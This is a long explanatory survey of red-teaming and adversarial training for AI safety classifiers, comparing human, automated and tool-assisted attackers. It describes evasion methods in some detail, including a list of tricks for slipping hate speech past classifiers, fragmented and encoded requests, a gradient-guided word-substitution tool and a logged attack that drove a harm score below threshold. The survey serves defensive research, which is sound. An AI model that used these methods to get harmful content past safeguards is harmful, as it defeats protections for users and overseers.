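# Human and automated adversaries in training safety classifiers: which finds the failures that are harder to detect

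## What is a safety classifier, and when is a failure of one hard to detect?

A safety classifier is a model that scores a text for harm and blocks or flags it when the score is high enough. Developers also call it a guard model or a filter. It is separate from the language model it protects, is often smaller, and outputs only a number or a label. A false negative is a harmful text that the classifier passes as safe, and a false positive is a harmless text that it blocks.

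Developers look for false negatives by attacking their own classifiers, then train the classifiers on the attacks that got through. They can pay people to write the attacks, generate them with programs, or give people software that helps write them. Whether people or programs find the failures that are harder to detect depends largely on which of at least four meanings of "harder to detect" is used.

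### Where the classifier sits

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with two classifiers around a chat model. The input classifier scores the user's request. The output classifier estimates, after each token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set level, the system stops the answer.

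A classifier that scores the request and the answer separately can miss some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a harmless-looking document, while others got the model to answer in substitute words that looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the request. The paper's remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request.

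Developers also differ in what they do when a classifier blocks text. When a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, the system sends the request to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A classifier can also filter a text generator's output without a user involved, discarding candidate texts until one scores low enough. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used this method in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) to keep descriptions of injury out of machine-written fiction.

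### From a score to a decision

The threshold is the score above which the classifier treats a text as harmful. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which covers safeguards for Bangla-language models, uses a classifier that gives each label a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The system refuses a text if "unsafe" gets 0.43 or more. Otherwise, it sends the text to review if no label gets more than 0.55, and lets it pass if one does. An alternative setting refuses from 0.35 upwards. If the classifier gives a text 0.40 for "unsafe" and 0.60 for "safe", the text passes under the main setting but is refused under the alternative, even though the classifier is the same.

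Many developers set the threshold at 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asian languages, suggests that this can be a poor choice. Two widely used guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their highest F1 scores at a threshold of around 0.1. F1 combines the share of blocked texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the classifier blocks. Some of a classifier's apparent weakness may therefore come from a badly chosen threshold, and a count of successful attacks means little without the threshold used.

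In a commercial service, the need to avoid refusing harmless requests usually limits how strict a classifier can be. Cunningham and colleagues first set their thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, whereas Sharma and colleagues' system had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Per million exchanges, that is about 500 flags compared with 3,800 additional refusals.

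Anthropic has at times deliberately accepted many more false positives so that fewer harmful requests slip past. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a "safety margin", in which classifiers trigger on requests the company believes to be benign. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Two months later, the company cut biology-related blocks by about 85% by rewriting the rules behind the classifier and retraining it. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

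### Why rare failures call for an attacker

Suppose a hypothetical classifier misses one in every 1,000 harmful texts. If one text in 50 is harmful, it misses one harmful text for every 50,000 texts it checks. Its false negative rate, which *TRACE* (2026) defines as the share of unsafe content that a guard model labels safe, is 0.1%.

If a classifier fails on one text in 50,000, a developer who labels 100,000 random texts should expect to find about two failures, and has roughly a one-in-seven chance of finding none. Two examples are very little to retrain on. Collecting 1,000 would take 50 million labels, while a service that handles 100 million texts would let 2,000 failures through. These numbers are invented but close to real ones. Ziegler and colleagues compared four classifiers on 100,033 fresh texts, and each missed two or three, too few to rank them.

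A clean result is weak evidence too, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how weak. Suppose a system fails either at rate *p* or at some smaller rate *rp*. A run of *n* independent tests without a failure multiplies the odds of the worse case by ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*))^*n*. To bring that factor down to a chosen value *τ*, a tester needs about

*n* ≈ −ln *τ* / (*p*(1 − *r*))

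tests. Put in one failure in 50,000, against a system half as bad, and it takes some 69,000 clean texts just to halve the odds, and about 230,000 to cut them to a tenth. Kaur writes about chat models, but the derivation does not depend on what is under test. At a failure rate of 1% the same formula asks for only about 138 prompts to halve the odds, so Kaur does not conclude that fixed tests are worthless, only that they cannot settle much about rare failures.

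An attacker doesn't sample prompts at random, so one attack campaign can provide more evidence than one random prompt. In Kaur's example, a campaign breaks a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, that is as much evidence as roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure on a fixed test where the weak system fails once in 1,000. But an attacker who breaks weak and strong systems equally often provides no evidence about which one is being tested, however high the success rate.

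### The adversarial training loop

An adversarial example is an input that someone writes or searches for because the classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial training repeatedly collects such examples and trains the classifier on them.

1. **Attack.** An adversary produces texts and checks their scores. Anything that looks harmful and scores below the threshold is a candidate.
2. **Label.** People decide whether each candidate really is harmful. Their careful judgement supplies the ground truth, meaning the correct label. Without this step the collection would fill up with harmless texts that the classifier was right to pass.
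3. **Retrain.** Developers add the labelled examples to the ordinary training data and train a new version. The ordinary data stays in so that the classifier does not learn to block everything that resembles an attack.
4. **Attack again.** The adversary goes to work on the new version. Developers track how many fresh attacks get through and how much effort each one costs, and they check that false positives have not crept up.

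There are three kinds of adversary. A human adversary writes inputs without machine help, often as a paid contractor or for a bounty. An automated adversary is a program or language model that generates inputs without a person writing each one. For example, Sharma and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of known techniques and asked it for new attacks. A tool-assisted adversary is a person who writes inputs with machine suggestions about which words to change.

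Programs have an advantage at the attack step because they can check thousands of scores in the time a person takes to write one text. They do less well at labelling. Ziegler and colleagues point out that if a language model could reliably identify which low-scoring texts were harmful, developers could extract that ability and use it as the new classifier.

### A classifier, a chat model and an agent are different targets

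Much of the evidence about attackers comes from systems that are not classifiers, and success means something different for each.

An attack on a classifier succeeds whenever a harmful text scores below the threshold. The same text generally gets the same score every time.

An attacker targeting a chat model wants a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give content its developers trained it to refuse. A person or a judge model (a language model used in a person's place) then has to read the answer and decide whether it is harmful. The answer also varies from run to run because the model picks its words partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that a refusal in one run does not rule out a harmful answer to the same request in another. Repeating a request can therefore work on a chat model when it would not work on a classifier.

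An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account. The usual attack on an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction, in something the agent reads, that is meant to override the instructions the agent should follow. The attack succeeds when the agent takes the action the attacker wants, and the planted text may contain nothing harmful. A request to forward a message, for example, is harmless in almost every context, so a classifier that scores content for harm has little evidence of an attack.

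A chat model behind a classifier is a mixed case, because an attack must pass the classifier and still get a useful answer from the model. Cunningham and colleagues found that disguising an attack can make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that fragmented the request and obscured the answer. A text that the classifier wrongly passes can therefore still be a poor attack on the whole system. Results about attackers apply best to classifiers when the attackers had to get past a classifier, and less well when they had to overcome a model's tendency to refuse.

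### Four meanings of "hard to detect"

**The classifier is confidently wrong.** With a threshold of 0.43, harmful texts that score 0.42 and 0.01 are both false negatives. A slightly lower threshold would catch the first, but catching the second would require a threshold too low for users to tolerate. A rule that sends uncertain cases to review would also miss the second. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guard models on two measures that penalize confident errors more heavily. The Brier score squares the gap between the score and the true label, giving 0.34 for the first text and 0.98 for the second. Negative log-likelihood takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label, giving 0.87 and 4.6.

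Collections of "difficult" examples can leave out this kind of failure because of how the examples are selected. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected prompts to which a group of classifiers together gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. This method does find attacks, since 70.1% of the selected prompts were marked "adversarial" in their source dataset, but it excludes a harmful prompt that the group scored at 0.02.

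A failure can be hard to detect because it takes a long time to find. Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Human attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against an older system, or one per 53,000. Against the exchange classifier they found two in 226,000, or one per 113,000, though a rate based on two events is imprecise. A later two-stage system matched the exchange classifier per query, but its vulnerabilities took people less time to find, 33 hours on average. Counting queries and counting hours can therefore give different results even when all the attackers are people. The choice of unit matters far more when comparing people with programs, because a program can send thousands of queries while a person drafts one, which makes the program look better per hour and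 worse per query.

**The failure survives retraining on other attackers' examples.** To test this, a developer trains one copy of the classifier on people's examples and another on an equal number of a program's, then tests each copy against the other attacker. Suppose training on people's examples fixes 90% of the failures the program finds, while training on the program's examples fixes only 30% of the failures people find. People would then have found something the program had not. In a related check, Ziegler and colleagues tested successive versions of one classifier on attacks aimed at the other versions. This meaning comes closest of the four to measuring whether an attacker adds anything, but testing for it takes a lot of compute because every comparison needs a new round of training.

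A failure is hard to detect when human labellers disagree about it. In Ziegler and colleagues' labelling, two people disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary texts and 10.2% of adversarial ones. On Ferrao and colleagues' borderline prompts, annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their labels matched the original dataset's for only 72% of prompts, and the mismatches were concentrated among adversarial prompts.

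### Ambiguity and severity

Disagreement between readers sometimes means that one of them missed a well-hidden harm, but it can also mean that the text has no settled label. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examines texts that language-model annotators labelled differently and finds three causes. In an operational failure, the annotator does the wrong task, for instance by marking a harmless answer unsafe because the question was harmful. Policy ambiguity arises when the rules do not cover a case clearly, as with harmful requests in a hypothetical scenario. Value pluralism means that people hold different views, for example about frank information on sex. Relabelling fixes operational failures and clearer rules fix ambiguity, but more labelling does not resolve differences in values. In all three cases, the attacker has not necessarily found anything dangerous.

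Attackers need a text that gets both a low score from the classifier and a verdict of "harmful", and texts at the edge of the rules are an easy way to get both. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors tended to produce borderline examples, more so against the more robust classifiers. An attacker who finds many failures may therefore have collected mostly arguable cases.

Severity therefore has to be measured separately. An egregious failure is a false negative whose harm is obvious and severe. Ziegler and colleagues had one researcher rate successful attacks from 1 to 10 without knowing which classifier each had beaten. The design was sensible, but it relied on one person's judgement of ten texts per classifier.

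Anthropic has proposed a more elaborate scheme that rates jailbreaks on four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The scheme is a reasonable guide to what a company should fix first. It is less suitable for comparing which attackers find the failures that are harder to detect, because it gives a failure a lower severity score if only a specialist could find it. That comparison would have to use only the first two criteria, capability and breadth.

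A failure can have serious institutional consequences and still rank low on harm. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got past its safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and it classed the bypass as a borderline case inside its safety margin. Anthropic was judging its own product, but outsiders can repeat its test by checking whether other models find the same vulnerabilities.

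### Counting attempts and counting goals

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of goals, on which an attack works. A goal is one harmful request, which the attacker may pursue many times. The choice between the two measures can reverse a result. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes the rate as typically a share of attempts, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) find in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the published figures are shares of goals.

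If each try succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In a hypothetical example, a person succeeds on 20% of tries and makes five per goal, while a program succeeds on 0.5% and makes 1,000 per goal.

| Attacker | Success per attempt | Attempts per goal | Goals reached at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
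| Person | 20% | 5 | 67% |
| Program | 0.5% | 1,000 | 99% |

The person's success rate per attempt is 40 times the program's, but the program achieves a larger share of its goals from its 223rd try onward. Both figures are correct. The success rate per attempt reflects the skill behind each try and how likely the attacker is to trigger an alarm before succeeding. Whether a determined attacker eventually succeeds is better measured by the share of goals achieved. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. This effect of repeated tries is one reason disputes over published success rates are so common.

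The formula assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, and real attacks break both assumptions. Some goals are much harder than others. Suppose the program's average of 0.5% comes from a 10% chance on one goal in 20 and no chance on the rest. After 1,000 tries it will have reached about 5% of its goals, rather than the 99% the formula gives. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for such differences by using a probability distribution for the success chance instead of a single value. Averaging over prompts also makes the success rate rise more slowly with more tries. For one prompt with a fixed chance, the probability that every try fails shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses measurements across many prompts in which the negative logarithm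 of the average success rate falls only as a power law, which is much slower.

Attempts also depend on one another. A person who has failed four times has usually learned something, so the fifth attempt is more likely to succeed. A program may instead produce hundreds of rewordings of one idea. When a trained generator keeps repeating a few kinds of output, this fault is called mode collapse. If the classifier already recognises the idea, all the rewordings fail, so 1,000 attempts are little more useful than one.

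## What kinds of failure do people find when they are paid to fool a classifier?

People who are paid to fool a classifier mostly find texts that are harmful because of their overall meaning, such as an insult made of polite words. The main evidence comes from four studies from 2019 to 2022, two of which targeted classifiers and two chatbots. The classifiers were small by present standards and looked for offensive language, so a current guard model would probably catch many of the tricks that fooled them. The method of repeated attack and retraining has stayed useful for longer, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to a different kind of harm in 2022.

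### Three rounds against one classifier

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, borrowed their procedure from secure programming contests, where one team writes software and another looks for its faults. They first trained a classifier, built on the 2018 language model BERT, with about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Then they asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers found offensive but the classifier marked as safe.

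The instructions asked workers for anything that would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance, without defining offence. Workers could earn five points per session, with two tries for each point, and learned at once whether a message had fooled the classifier. The points had no cash value, though the researchers paid bonuses for good effort. Half the time, workers also received a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied.

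The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages in each round, then retrained the classifier. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one.

| Round | Messages that passed the original classifier | Messages that passed every classifier in use | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% | 4.56 |
| 2 | 76% | 31% | 2.56 |
| 3 | 83% | 18% | 1.6 |

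By the third round, the workers' messages fooled the original classifier more often than at the start, so the falling scores come from the retraining and not from the workers getting worse. With the retraining, the number of messages they needed per success rose from about 1.3 in round 1 to 5.5 in round 3.

For comparison, the researchers collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to fool. Annotators then read 100 messages of each kind without knowing which was which. Profanity appeared in 13% of the ordinary messages and none of the adversarial ones. Negation was more common in the adversarial messages (23%, compared with 12% of the ordinary ones), as were figurative language (19% compared with 11%) and messages that only make sense with some knowledge of the world (14% compared with 8%). With 100 messages of each kind, the differences in figurative language and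 world knowledge could be due to chance. Word counts over all the data also show the differences in profanity and negation. A listed swear word appeared in 18.2% of ordinary messages and 1.2% of those from the third adversarial round, while "not" appeared in 2.8% of ordinary messages and 9.8% of those from the third round.

The targets also changed. Bullying fell from 60% of the ordinary sample to 28% of the adversarial one, and attacks on protected groups rose from 16% to 25%.

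### Keeping the harm and changing the words

These differences arise because people can write and recognize insults that a simple classifier misses. The classifier has learned which words and patterns went with the label "offensive" in its training comments. Swearing is a reliable sign of offense in Wikipedia arguments, so it weighs heavily in the score. A person who wants to insult somebody can use a metaphor instead of a swear word, and can easily tell from reading the sentence that it is still an insult.

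A program that swaps words needs something else to check whether the edited sentence is still harmful. Dinan and colleagues point out that a small edit can greatly change a sentence's meaning, and that a person notices this where a weaker model does not. Many of a program's candidates may therefore pass the classifier because they are no longer harmful.

People also fool classifiers with messages that are offensive only in context. In a fourth collection, workers saw part of a friendly conversation and had to continue it offensively. Their average score went back up from 1.6 to 2.89 against the best classifier so far, and their messages got shorter. A few words of encouragement, harmless by themselves, are cruel as a reply to someone who has just asked about hurting themselves. Three rounds of hardening did little to help the classifier catch such messages because it had learned from single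 messages. After training on the new examples, a version that read the conversation reached an F1 score of 66.4 out of 100, compared with 59.0 for one that read only the last message. Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 exchange classifier addresses the same weakness.

### What retraining bought

On held-out adversarial messages from the three single-message rounds, the classifier trained on people's attacks reached an F1 of 67.6, while one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages reached 41.8. On the third round alone, the scores were 59.9 and 13.7, so more ordinary messages would have been a poor substitute for the attacks.

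The final classifier also produced more false positives. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, 85% of the original classifier's flags were correct, compared with 71% for the final one, while the share of offensive comments it caught rose only from 82% to 86%. Some of this change may be due to greater strictness, because the researchers also adjusted a constant in the classifier's output after training, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. The adversarial tests could not measure how serious the problem was, because their harmless messages came from friendly small talk, and few of those resemble an attack.

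### The same method against chatbots

In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021), including two of the 2019 authors, had workers try to goad chatbots into saying something unsafe during 14-turn conversations. There were no numbered rounds. The team collected 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. Annotators labelled about 40% of the messages offensive, and a third of the offensive messages came from the bots.

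Workers often started with profanity, according to the longer first version of *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). Existing classifiers caught that easily, so the data were of little use. The researchers rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive subjects. Using a logistic regression that controlled for the bot and the worker's experience, they estimated that the change lowered the odds that a worker's own message was offensive by about 30% and raised the odds that later raters judged a bot's reply unsafe by about a fifth.

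When the workers marked the replies themselves, the effect was much larger, with the odds of an unsafe reply doubling under the new instructions. Attackers who have been told what a clever attack looks like may be too ready to believe that theirs succeeded, in which case a failure count based on their judgments will be too high.

Workers also improved with practice. With each further message in a conversation, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15%, which compounds to roughly a fivefold increase over twelve messages. Xu and colleagues think workers were learning the weak points of the particular bot they were talking to. Workers also improved from one task to the next, though by less, and those who did well on their first task were more likely to take on more. Short, one-off assignments would lose all three advantages.

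A classifier trained on the 2019 data, among other sets, scored an F1 of 85.9 on attacks of the 2019 kind but only 60.7 on the new conversations. Adding the new conversations to its training data raised the second score to 80.8. The score was still 78.3 when the classifier saw one message at a time, so context explains little of the gain. People produced both sets of attacks, but the failures they found depended on whether they were writing offensive messages themselves or drawing them out of a bot.

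A chatbot replied safely to 55% of a set of attacks with no classifier around it, 78.2% with the 2019 classifier, and 94.4% with the retrained one. The test used 180 stored conversations, so nobody could adapt their attacks to the retrained classifier. The table of rounds above suggests that adapting attackers would have lowered the 94.4% figure.

### Hate speech in four rounds

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) used 20 trained annotators, who cost more than crowdworkers on piece rates. The annotators earned £16 an hour, met daily and had experts on call. Over four months they wrote 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful, to try to fool a classifier initially trained on 468,928 examples from 11 public datasets.

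They also addressed the lack of false positives. From the second round on, half of each round consisted of edited copies in which an annotator reversed the correct label with the smallest change possible, for example by replacing an ethnic group with the local council. This uses the attacker's skill in reverse, to remove the harm from a text.

| Round | Entries | Hateful entries passed as harmless | Harmless entries flagged as hateful | All errors |
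|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 49.2% | 64.6% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 29.7% | 38.9% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 35.1% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 31.7% | 23.7% | 27.7% |

(The paper's prose swaps the two middle columns for the first and last rounds, but the numbers of entries fit the figures given here.)

The overall error rate halved, but after the second round all of the improvement was in false positives. False negatives rose in the third round and in the fourth were still above their second-round level. By then annotators had months of practice and were visiting hateful forums for material, so Vidgen and colleagues are probably right that the figures understate how much the classifier had improved. Still, people did not run out of ways to get hate past the classifier in these four rounds.

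Many of the tricks came from the researchers, who gave annotators a list drawn from earlier work before the second round. For hateful texts the list included:

- a neutral or friendly opening that a later clause undoes
- a rhetorical question
- a long or convoluted sentence that spreads the hostility thinly
- a rare insult in place of a common one
- warm words such as "love" in a hostile sentence
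- deliberate misspellings and extra spaces

For harmless texts, annotators quoted hate in order to condemn it, swore without attacking anyone, or insulted an object or an institution.

The classifiers missed 18% of threats and 25% of dehumanising texts, but 46% of "animosity", meaning implicit or subtle abuse, and 55% of texts that supported hateful groups or events, though there were only 207 of these. The failures therefore tended to be milder, and they also tended to be more open to dispute. In the second round, the annotators who checked each other's entries agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. As the share of animosity grew, alpha fell to 0.55 and then 0.52. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors similarly drifted towards borderline examples.

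How the attacks were organised seems to have mattered more than the number of rounds. On the fourth round's test, the final classifier had an F1 score, averaged over hateful and harmless texts, of 76.0. A classifier trained only on the second round's roughly 8,000 entries scored 74.9. One trained only on the first round, when annotators relied only on their own ingenuity and the classifier's feedback, scored 52.4. The second round introduced both the list of tricks and the edited pairs, so their effects can't be separated.

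### One attacker's examples may not cover another's

During the second round, Vidgen and colleagues noticed that their classifier did well on test entries by annotators who had also written training entries. When they held some annotators out of the training data, performance dropped substantially, because the classifier had partly learned the habits of the ten annotators. After that, they filled about half of every test set with entries by people whose work was not in the training data.

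A classifier retrained on some human attackers' examples can still fail on another person's. If a study compares only a handful of people with programs, its results may therefore reflect those individuals rather than people in general.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is the best source on how much attackers differ. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. In this Anthropic study, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on chat models. About 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 each, compared with an average of 28 for the others. According to a statistical model of each worker's skill, some were particularly effective and others were not. Allowing for these differences did not change which chat models came out as safest, but the collected attacks mostly reflect the ideas of those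 50 or so workers.

Readers also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated the attacks' success on a five-point scale. Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and also leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that attackers see their own successes differently from everyone else. The targets here were chat models. With a classifier, the score shows whether a text got through, but people can disagree just as much about whether the text was harmful enough to count.

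### What paid attackers cost and what they leave out

Ganguli and colleagues paid most workers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. Workers claimed success about 35% of the time, so each claimed success cost roughly $4 to $5 before anyone checked it. A developer can afford a thousand failures at that price. Trained annotators like Vidgen's cost more, and so do the people who train and supervise them.

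Paying by the piece encourages repetition. Some of Ganguli and colleagues' workers repeatedly asked for an insult that targeted a particular group and began with a particular letter, changing only the group and the letter. Vidgen's annotators did something similar on an hourly wage, so piece rates are not the whole explanation. They filled one sentence pattern with different identities, partly to cover every group and partly to raise the rate at which they fooled the classifier, until the researchers banned the practice. People with a target to meet can repeat themselves much as trained generators do in mode collapse.

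These studies give little evidence that fatigue limits workers, though it plausibly could. In Xu and colleagues' study, success rose in later tasks, whereas serious fatigue should have lowered it. But those tasks were voluntary, so tired workers could have stopped.

The evidence on distress has a similar gap. Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about the content, let them choose subjects they could tolerate, and reported that people mostly enjoyed the work. Their survey of the reviewers who read other people's attacks was optional and went out after ten tasks, so anyone who quit earlier never received it. Letting workers avoid subjects is decent, but it may also affect the results. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common subjects in the sample that reviewers tagged, and these are harms that a classifier most needs to catch.

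Other gaps reflect what the workers knew. The chat models had learned some programming from their training data, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for malicious code. Anthropic staff who tried the models informally found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the published collection contained no attacks of that type. Some crowdworkers did ask about explosives and drugs, but the researchers could not tell whether those workers knew enough chemistry to judge the answers. This seriously limits how far the early results apply to current classifiers, several of which guard against help with biological weapons.

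People's language and background also limit which failures they find. All of Vidgen's entries are in English, and 60% of the annotators were British. Xu and colleagues used only English-speaking annotators in the United States, and warn that labelling by consensus can miss content that offends groups with few members among the annotators. About four in five of the 115 workers who answered Ganguli and colleagues' survey were white, and about two-thirds had a degree. Because the attack data were anonymous, the researchers could not check whether the workers' backgrounds affected their attacks.

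### Who attacks, and with what instructions

In interviews reported in *Organization Matters* (2025), some red teamers described their job as standing in for hackers and looking for security flaws. Those at technology companies more often described interpreting and judging a system's responses, and one compared the work to content moderation. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that the usual framing of the task sidelines harms such as reinforcing racial stereotypes, marginalising dialects and excluding non-Western ways of knowing. A person looking for security flaws is unlikely to report these harms, even when they are plainly visible in the system's responses.

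In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people. The recruits ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals and security practitioners, and open competitions also draw people who sign up on their own. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises described as testing the same system for the same harm may give attackers almost entirely different instructions.

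To measure the effect of instructions, the researchers rewrote five real sets of them, including Ganguli and colleagues' and one from Xu and colleagues' project. They gave the rewritten sets to a language model, which made 22,500 attacks on five other models. Instructions that named a broad harm or one very specific harm led to more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined harm.

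Feffer and colleagues varied only the wording of the instructions, so their comparison isolates its effect, but their attacker was a program and their targets were chat models. Xu and colleagues still provide better evidence about people. When they changed the instructions, both what paid workers wrote and how often it worked changed. If wording matters this much, an exercise may find no failures of a particular kind only because nobody asked for them.

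## What happened when one classifier was attacked by people, by paraphrasing software and by people with tools?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the closest early test of whether people or programs find the failures that are harder to detect. Ziegler and colleagues used unaided people, paraphrasing software and people with a word-substitution tool to attack successive versions of one classifier, and retrained it on what each attack produced. By the end, contractors needed about twice as long to find a failure, but the results don't show which of the three attacks caused the improvement. A researcher with the tool still got a clearly severe failure past the retrained classifier in about 40 minutes.

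### A filter for injuries in fiction

The classifier filtered the output of a story generator. Given three sentences of fan fiction, a language model proposed a fourth, and the classifier blocked it if it described or implied a new physical injury to a person or animal, or made an existing injury worse. After a block, the generator tried again, up to 100 times. The researchers chose injury arbitrarily, as a simple harm that ordinary readers can recognise. Injury also suits a comparison of attackers, because nobody needed to know chemistry or programming to write or judge an attack.

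The classifier was DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with 304 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small even in 2022. The researchers trained the baseline version on 166,210 labelled snippets, each a three-sentence prompt and its continuation. About 10% of these snippets contained an injury, compared with 2.4% in a random sample. Labellers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and the researchers counted "Unsure" as an injury in training. The baseline had some defence against attack, because they trained every version with a method that automatically makes slight changes to the inputs so that the classifier learns to tolerate them.

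The researchers used a threshold of 0.05 while collecting attacks for training. For the final tests they lowered it to about 0.002, the strictest setting at which raters still liked the filtered stories almost as much as unfiltered ones. At that setting, the classifiers blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations. This is tolerable in a story generator because one harmless sentence is often as good as another, but not in a chat service, where users want an answer to a particular question. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, began from a refusal rate of 0.1%. The attackers in Redwood's final tests therefore faced a much stricter filter than someone attacking a commercial service would.

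### Three sources of attacks

In the first round, contractors typed a prompt and a continuation into a web page and saw the classifier's score. They could submit the snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it contained an injury. The researchers gathered 1,492 training examples this way. Partway through, they switched to a version of the classifier trained on the early attacks, hoping that later attacks would be more varied.

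Labellers found an injury in only 46% of these snippets, although the writers believed they all contained one. Xu and colleagues' chatbot attackers were similarly overconfident. Redwood's contractors could also write continuations that the story generator would hardly ever produce. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this partly for convenience and partly because they expect a future AI system trying to evade a filter would not limit itself to likely sentences.

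For the second round, the researchers had GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrase the manual examples. They instructed it to change names and details but keep the events, and above all to preserve any injury in the last sentence. They discarded paraphrases that the classifier blocked and kept sampling until they had five to ten per snippet, 12,514 in total.

Only 21% of the paraphrases contained an injury, less than half the share among the originals. Part of this drop probably comes from the selection, because a paraphrase that no longer contains an injury passes the classifier easily, while many that still contain one would have been discarded. People therefore still had to label every paraphrase. The researchers think paraphrasing helped because people can judge texts faster than they can write them.

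In the third round, contractors rewrote existing snippets with the help of the tool, producing 4,904 training examples. The table gives the approximate number of injurious examples from each source, calculated from the published percentages.

| Source | Training examples | Share labelled injurious | Injurious examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without tools | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| Paraphrasing software | 12,514 | 21% | 2,630 |
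| People with the tool | 4,904 | 62% | 3,040 |

The paraphrasing software generated about two-thirds of the adversarial examples but only about two-fifths of those that described an injury. The examples without an injury still helped somewhat to prevent false positives.

The paraphrasing software was a limited automated adversary. It reworded attacks that people had written, so every idea in the second round came from people. Redwood also tried to train a language model to write its own attacks, but failed. The experiment therefore can't show what a program would have found by itself.

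### How the tool helped

Contractors using the tool started with a snippet that contained an injury and edited it, keeping the injury, until the classifier's score fell below the threshold. The tool helped them in two ways.

It highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. A classifier represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The tool measured how sharply the classifier's output would change if those numbers changed slightly. For an output *f* and an embedding *e*ᵢ of the *i*-th token, this measure, called saliency, is the size of the gradient:

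saliency of token *i* = ‖∂*f* / ∂*e*ᵢ‖

Clicking a token then opened a list of replacements. A second language model suggested tokens to fit the gap, and the tool ranked them by how much they lowered the score. Contractors could insert new tokens in the same way, or ignore the suggestions and type their own.

Neither feature checks whether the text still describes an injury. A replacement that turns a weapon into a kitchen utensil may rank first because it removes the harm, so the contractor had to reject such replacements. The contractor also had to fix the grammar.

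Ziegler and colleagues published a log of one attack on the version trained on the manual examples. The starting snippet, about a search among a hundred bodies, scored 0.67. Fifteen minutes later, suggested replacements had lowered the score to 0.066. The attacker added a clause by hand, and the score rose to 0.11. More suggestions cut it to 0.0059, further editing by hand raised it to 0.072, and after another round of both, the attacker submitted the text at 0.002, 23 minutes after starting. Near the end, the sentence still mentioned the bodies, but its grammar was so poor that a reader could take them for a figure of speech, which means the classifier was no longer missing a clear description of death.

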